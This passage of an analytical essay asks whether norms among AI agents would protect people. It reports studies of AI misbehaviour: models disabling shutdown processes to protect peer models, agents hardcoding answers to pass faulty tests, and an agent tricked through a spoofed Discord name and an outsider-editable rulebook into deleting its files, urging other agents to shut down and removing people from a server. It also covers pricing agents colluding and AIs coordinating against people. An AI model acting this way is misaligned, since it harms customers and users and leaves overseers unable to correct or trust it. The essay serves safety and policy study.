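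Akkil and colleagues attribute these changes to the norms of the surrounding agents. However, each model also played fewer roles in the mixed town. Anchor, the worst offender in the later rebuild, ran on Gemini in the mixed town, so its absence from the Grok group may explain part of that group's improvement. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because another agent, Kade, had committed crimes in 3.6 per cent of its actions when it ran on Grok. Rerunning the mixed town with the roles swapped would help separate the two explanations.

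A change as small as moving to a new channel can also matter. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher changed a Discord display name to match that of the owner of an agent called Ash. In a channel where Ash had already refused the researcher's requests, it checked the account's permanent ID number and refused again. In a new private channel, Ash had no record of those requests, accepted the name as proof of identity, and deleted its own memory and instruction files when asked. A warning or sanction that Ash had received in the first channel would also have been missing from the second.

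Rephrasing a request sometimes persuades an agent to comply, but not always. Ash refused to forge the sender's address on an email, even after a researcher presented this as a harmless exercise. Another researcher persuaded Ash to help write a constitution for its Discord server and to save a link to the document, which the researcher could edit. The researcher later added special days to the document, each with its own instructions. Ash initially refused to follow them about half the time, but always complied after the researcher reworded them.

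On one of these days, Ash tried to trick other agents into shutting down. It also sent the constitution to another agent without being asked, which gave the researcher a way to influence that agent too. When the researcher added a list of banned members with accusations against them, Ash enforced it by removing people from the server. To fix the problem, the owner would have had to remove the link and stop Ash from taking rules from a document that outsiders could edit. Punishing Ash would not have been enough, because the researcher could have rewritten the rules again the next day.

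## Would norms among AI agents protect people?

Agents could learn their group's rules, judge offenders accurately and punish them fairly, and still harm everyone outside the group. The standard example is a group of sellers that keeps prices high by punishing any seller that offers customers a better deal.

### Sellers that punish price cuts

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let simple learning programs set prices in simulated markets, usually with two sellers. The programs had no prior knowledge of the market, no way to communicate and no instruction to collude. Each kept a table estimating how much profit a price would eventually bring, given the prices all sellers had recently charged. The program usually picked the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tried one at random, and then updated the estimate for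 that price based on the result.

After learning for hundreds of thousands of rounds, the programs typically charged somewhat less than a monopolist would, but much more than competing sellers would. A seller that cut its price set off a temporary price war, after which prices gradually recovered. High prices alone would not have proved collusion. Waltman and Kaymak had earlier found them among programs with no memory, which could not have punished a price cut and may just have failed to find the most profitable price.

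A short price war can be enough to make undercutting unprofitable, as an example market in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) shows. Four sellers each pay 1 to supply an item. Each earns 0.08 per round if they all charge the competitive price of 1.33, and 0.20 if they all charge the monopoly price of 2.05. A seller that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 earns 0.34, a gain of 0.14. If everyone then drops to the competitive price, that seller earns 0.12 less per round than before the cut, so two rounds of price war more than cancel its gain.

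Lee ran this market with language models, using the cheapest model from each of four providers with reasoning off or at its minimum. Lee prompted the models to seek the highest long-run profit and did not mention coordination or undercutting. The table shows the last 50 of 200 rounds for some of the markets. In the third column, zero is the profit from competing and 100 per cent is the profit from the monopoly price.

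| Models running the four sellers | Average price | Share of the extra monopoly profit | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1.91 | 79% | 19 of 20 |
| Gemini | 2.29 | 72% | 19 of 20 |
| DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% | 14 of 20 |
| GPT | 2.62 | −15% | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% | 20 of 20 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% | 5 of 20 |

The GPT sellers earned less than competing sellers would, but customers did not benefit, because prices usually drifted so far above the monopoly level that many customers bought nothing. Every Gemini seller opened at a price of 3.00, and in four of the Gemini markets prices stayed there. Each seller in those markets earned less than half of what it would have earned under competition, yet the agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

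It is less clear that the agents enforced these prices. In the first 30 rounds, Claude and Gemini sellers lowered their own price after about half of all new undercuts by a rival. Later they did so only about one time in five, so a seller that cut its price then would usually have avoided a price war. Fear of a price war may still have kept prices up. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which Fish and colleagues inserted worries about price wars into agents' reasoning, and the agents then charged more. If fear alone sustains a norm, the norm could break down once a seller cuts its price and no price war follows.

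Other conditions also weaken collusion. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that two language-model sellers instructed to plan for the long term charged 22 per cent more than the competitive price. The markup fell to 10 per cent when one seller pursued only immediate profit, and to 7 per cent when one had less data about the market. Three patient sellers charged 36 per cent more than the competitive price, but four charged 11 per cent more and five only 3 per cent.

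Using different models does not reliably keep prices competitive. When Keppo and colleagues paired a larger model with a smaller one, prices stayed 21 per cent above the competitive level because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. In Lee's markets, Gemini and Claude sellers together captured more of the monopoly profit than sellers using either model alone.

The way an owner connects a model to the market also affects prices. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) compared two setups in which agents played against copies of themselves. Agents that saw all sellers' recent prices and set a new price each round could keep prices high, while agents that saw a summary of their own profits and chose a range of prices for the next 25 rounds moved towards competitive prices. An auditor who checked only the model and its prompt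 could miss this difference.

### Setting AIs to watch AIs

Sellers keep quiet about high prices because they all profit from them. If agents had conflicting interests, some might gain by exposing the others. The science fiction writer David Brin built a proposal on this idea in a 2023 *Wired* essay. Brin argues that societies have restrained powerful people mainly by setting them against one another, as rival companies, parties and lawyers. For example, a person facing a clever lawyer hires another clever lawyer. People may be unable to keep up with advanced AIs, but other AIs could, if they were rewarded for catching offenders.

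For this to work, an offender must not be able to vanish or hide among its copies. Brin would therefore give each AI a lasting identity, tied to a particular piece of hardware, and have people and other AIs refuse to deal with any AI that lacks one. This would stop cheats from escaping sanctions by simply taking a new name.

*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) tested whether agents would expose a colleague. Each team had three agents running on the same model and a fourth that followed a script. Each of the three had to write a short program that passed five tests, but one test contradicted the instructions, so a program that followed the instructions could not pass them all. In 140 of the teams, the scripted agent announced in the team chat that it had cheated on its own faulty test and that everyone did so.

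Claude Opus 5.5 agents told the user about this in at least 90 per cent of their final reports, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 agents in 87 per cent. Agents on the other five models did so in 0 to 20 per cent. Agents on one of these models, GPT-5.6 Sol, never opened the chat, so they had nothing to report. Telling agents that a human auditor would read the chat made no clear difference to reporting.

The two Claude models were also the only ones whose agents never cheated, so the agents most willing to expose misconduct were those that least needed watching. A mixed population might still need only a few such agents, if they see the misconduct and somebody acts on their reports.

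Only two agents confronted the scripted agent about its cheating. Both were Claude Opus agents, and they urged it to tell its user. Others took its message as guidance. Among DeepSeek V4 Pro agents, 98 per cent cheated after reading the message or having the chance to read it, compared with 78 per cent when the scripted agent was silent and 45 per cent when it announced that it had reported its faulty test honestly. One agent on another model, Kimi K3, inferred a norm from a single message by one member, reasoning that "the team norm is to hardcode for broken suites", meaning to write the expected answer straight into the program.

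Another hopeful proposal is to train AIs to be people's allies. Learning agents would live in a simulated world where food is plentiful and cooperation brings in more. Some agents, like AIs, could return after death as copies that still hold grudges, while others, like people, would die permanently. Every agent would lose reward whenever an agent of the second kind died, so all would have a reason to protect them. The agents would cooperate by default and retaliate in kind against those that harm others.

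A critic of this proposal replied that the result depends on the size of the loss. If the loss is very large, agents will prevent killings, but people can suffer many other harms, and nobody knows how to define them all precisely enough to train against them. If it is smaller, an agent might still gain by killing, and the others would have to catch it. Suppose an agent gives up 1 point to check another agent and gains 50 for catching a killer. Checking is then worthwhile only while more than one agent in 50 is a killer, so the agents stop checking before they have found every killer.

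The proposal's author accepted that some offenders would persist but expected this outcome to be better than the plausible alternatives. Whether it would be good enough depends on how much harm a single offender can do. A marketplace can survive one dishonest seller in 50, but even one AI that was willing and able to kill large numbers of people would be unacceptable.

### Why AIs might leave people out

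Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, thinks rivalry between AIs would not protect people for long. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that AIs far more intelligent than people could coordinate by reasoning about one another's code. People could not join in because they cannot reliably reason about such code. Twenty such AIs with different goals would then probably cooperate with one another but not with humanity.

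The two sellers in the opening table both lie unless something penalises them. If each could read the other's program, it could follow the rule "be honest if I can prove that the other will be honest". Andrew Critch and colleagues have studied such programs, which can cooperate without repeated meetings or punishment. Two AIs could use the same method to make a reliable deal that harms people.

An AI could defeat Brin's rewards by bribing a rival not to expose it. Suppose the AI stands to gain 100 by cheating people, and the rival would earn 10 by exposing it. The AI could offer the rival 20 to stay silent, and both would be better off. But if ten rivals could each expose it and each wanted more than 10 for their silence, the bribes would total more than the 100 it stood to gain. Brin's proposal therefore needs many watchers that decide separately. Ten copies of one model might not do so,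 since they could all accept the same bribe for the same reasons.

Critch and colleagues studied transparent programs, but nobody can prove how one of today's language models will behave by examining its billions of parameters. Lee's four sellers coordinated poorly when each came from a different provider, although they were cheap models with little reasoning. Yudkowsky's argument concerns much more capable systems, so these results do not refute it, but they suggest that AIs with a shared interest do not automatically coordinate as it predicts.

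Critics of a society built on voluntary exchange between people and AIs compare people's prospects with those of orangutans. Rules of voluntary exchange have made people much richer, but orangutans cannot make contracts or go to court, and people have cleared much of the orangutans' forest. Orangutans are better than people at some things, but this has not made them partners in the human economy. Any protection they have comes mostly from people who care about them, which Hume would have called kindness rather than justice.

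Unlike orangutans, people write the laws, own the computers and train the AIs. The comparison is a warning about what could happen if people lost those positions. Part of the comparison applies even if AIs never break the rules, because people make systematic mistakes. A much cleverer AI could offer them trades that they accept freely but that leave them worse off, and a ban on theft and force would not prevent this.

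### Conditions that could disappear

The contract among agents that Hutchins describes works only if the members deal with one another often, can hold one another to the rules, and gain more by cooperating than by acting alone. Each condition could fail for people.

AIs and people would no longer deal with each other often if they split into separate tribes. This could happen without any hostility, because AIs can exchange information far faster with each other than with people and might come to deal mostly among themselves. Their rules would then have to be good for "the group", but the contract does not specify whether the group includes people. Asking "what if everybody did that?" does not settle this, because the answer depends on who counts as everybody. Similarly, people usually cooperate better within nations than across borders, though trade and shared law can narrow the gap.

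There are some early signs of such a split. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) had language models choose between two items, one described by a person and the other by a model. The table shows how often models and people chose the item described by GPT-4.

| | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Product descriptions | 89% | 36% |
| Abstracts of scientific papers | 78% | 61% |
| Film summaries | 70% | 58% |

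Only 13 research assistants supplied the human choices, and the models are now old. In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) accept that the models may have reacted to a writing style rather than favouring other AIs as such. A seller who wrote without AI would lose business either way, and might have to pay for a model's help to compete.

Favouritism might also divide AIs. TRAILS's *AI Hiring Tools May Favor Their Own Work, UMD Study Finds* describes research by Jiannan Xu, a doctoral student at the University of Maryland, suggesting that models screening job applicants may favour résumés they generated over those written by people or competing models. Such divisions would make AIs less likely to form a single group, but would not help a person who wrote a résumé without AI.

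Protecting another AI from people is more serious than preferring its writing. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, all eight models acted to protect another model without being told to, for example by disabling a shutdown process. They did so more when the other model had been cooperative. Indirect reciprocity could therefore strengthen loyalty among AIs at the expense of the people in charge of them.

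If AIs became much more powerful than people, people would lose the ability to hold them to the rules. The rough equality of power that Hart described holds among individual people but less among states, and a state that conquers another can use the conquered state's land and factories. An AI that seized computers could likewise use them at once to run more copies of itself, so it might gain more by taking them than by trading for them. Within a country, laws limit private armies and taxes limit fortunes, but both depend on a government that is stronger than any of its subjects and still answers to them.

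The third condition fails if AIs no longer need people. The seller in the earlier example could gain 30 by cheating once but would lose 90 if everyone then refused to deal with it. If it cheats a person, only people refuse, and they make up a fifth of its business, it loses 18, which is less than it gains. Their refusal deters the seller only if they account for more than a third of its business, or if enough AI agents join the boycott.

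Optimists reply that trade can benefit both sides even if one is better at everything. Suppose an AI can write 100 reports or make 50 repairs in an hour, while a person can write one report or make two repairs. In the time each takes to make one repair, the AI could write two reports and the person could write half a report. Both gain if the AI gives the person one report for each repair.

But the AI would never give more than two reports for a repair, so the person can earn at most four reports an hour. If the land and energy that keep the person alive could instead power machines worth more than that, whoever controls those resources gains by using them for machines. The theory shows that a bargain exists, but the person may be unable to live on what they earn from it.

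### What might keep people inside the system?

People can protect themselves most directly by keeping the power to sanction agents. Customers acting separately have little of this power. In Lee's market, they forgo about 24 per cent of potential purchases at the monopoly price, compared with 2 per cent at the competitive price, but sellers still earn more than twice as much at the monopoly price. A body that can fine or remove agents on customers' behalf would have much more effect, as institutions with authority over the peers do in some simulations.

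Agents must not be able to interfere with this power to sanction them. A shutdown command is a weak threat if a model sympathetic to the target can disable it. If Yudkowsky is right that capable AIs would strike a deal with one another, people also shouldn't rely on AIs to sanction each other. Human sanctions can work against a split into tribes, because an agent that prefers its own kind still has to avoid the penalty. These sanctions fail when power becomes too unequal, so people have to establish control before they need it.

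People's control of resources offers some protection against that. Agents need electricity, computers and people to maintain the buildings where the computers are housed. As long as people can withhold these, even an agent with no human customers has a reason to respect human rules. This protection lasts only until robots can do the maintenance or AIs own the supplies.

It also has a second-order problem. A company that cuts off a dangerous but profitable agent loses that business, perhaps to a rival that keeps the agent running, while everyone shares the benefit of stopping it. A rule binding all suppliers would remove the rival's advantage, but it would have to cover suppliers in every country where the agent could run. And the few people who own the data centres might not use their control for everyone else's benefit.

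Sanctioning AI agents is difficult partly because the penalty must be something that matters to the agent. Legal duties on operators, the people or companies that run the agents, avoid this difficulty because operators already have money, a reputation and liberty to lose. Operators also live among people, even if their agents deal mostly with other AIs.

Pricing agents show how hard such duties can be to write. Competition law generally requires an agreement, as Lee notes, but these sellers never make one. A law aimed at whoever raises the price might also miss the sellers who profit most. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini sellers tended to set the high price, but DeepSeek sellers made more money by charging slightly less. A duty could instead apply to every operator whose agent keeps prices well above the competitive level, whatever its reasoning. Researchers can calculate that level exactly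 in a simulation, but a regulator would have to estimate it in a real market, and operators would dispute the estimate.

Requiring operators to forbid collusion in their prompts would be simpler, but the evidence that it works is mixed. Sellers running on GPT-5-mini responded to such an instruction in Keppo and colleagues' pricing game. In Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' markets, the same model colluded more when its prompt prohibited collusion. Operators would do better to test their agents against copies of themselves and against rivals, using the same price data and settings as in the market. Keppo and colleagues also discuss limits on sharing data, and note that the US Justice Department's case against the software company RealPage targeted information-sharing between competitors.

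Reports by agents could help regulators if they reach someone outside the group that profits. The Claude agents in Ozer and colleagues' experiment told their user about a cheat. But a pricing agent that told its user about a cartel would be telling the company that collects the extra profit. To protect customers, the agent would have to be able to report to a regulator without its operator's permission, and the regulator would have to check its claims, since agents also make false reports.

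None of these duties would restrain an AI that its operator could no longer control, and fining the operator would not restore control. Before releasing a system that might become capable of escaping human control, the operator would have to show that people could still stop it even if it and other AIs resisted.
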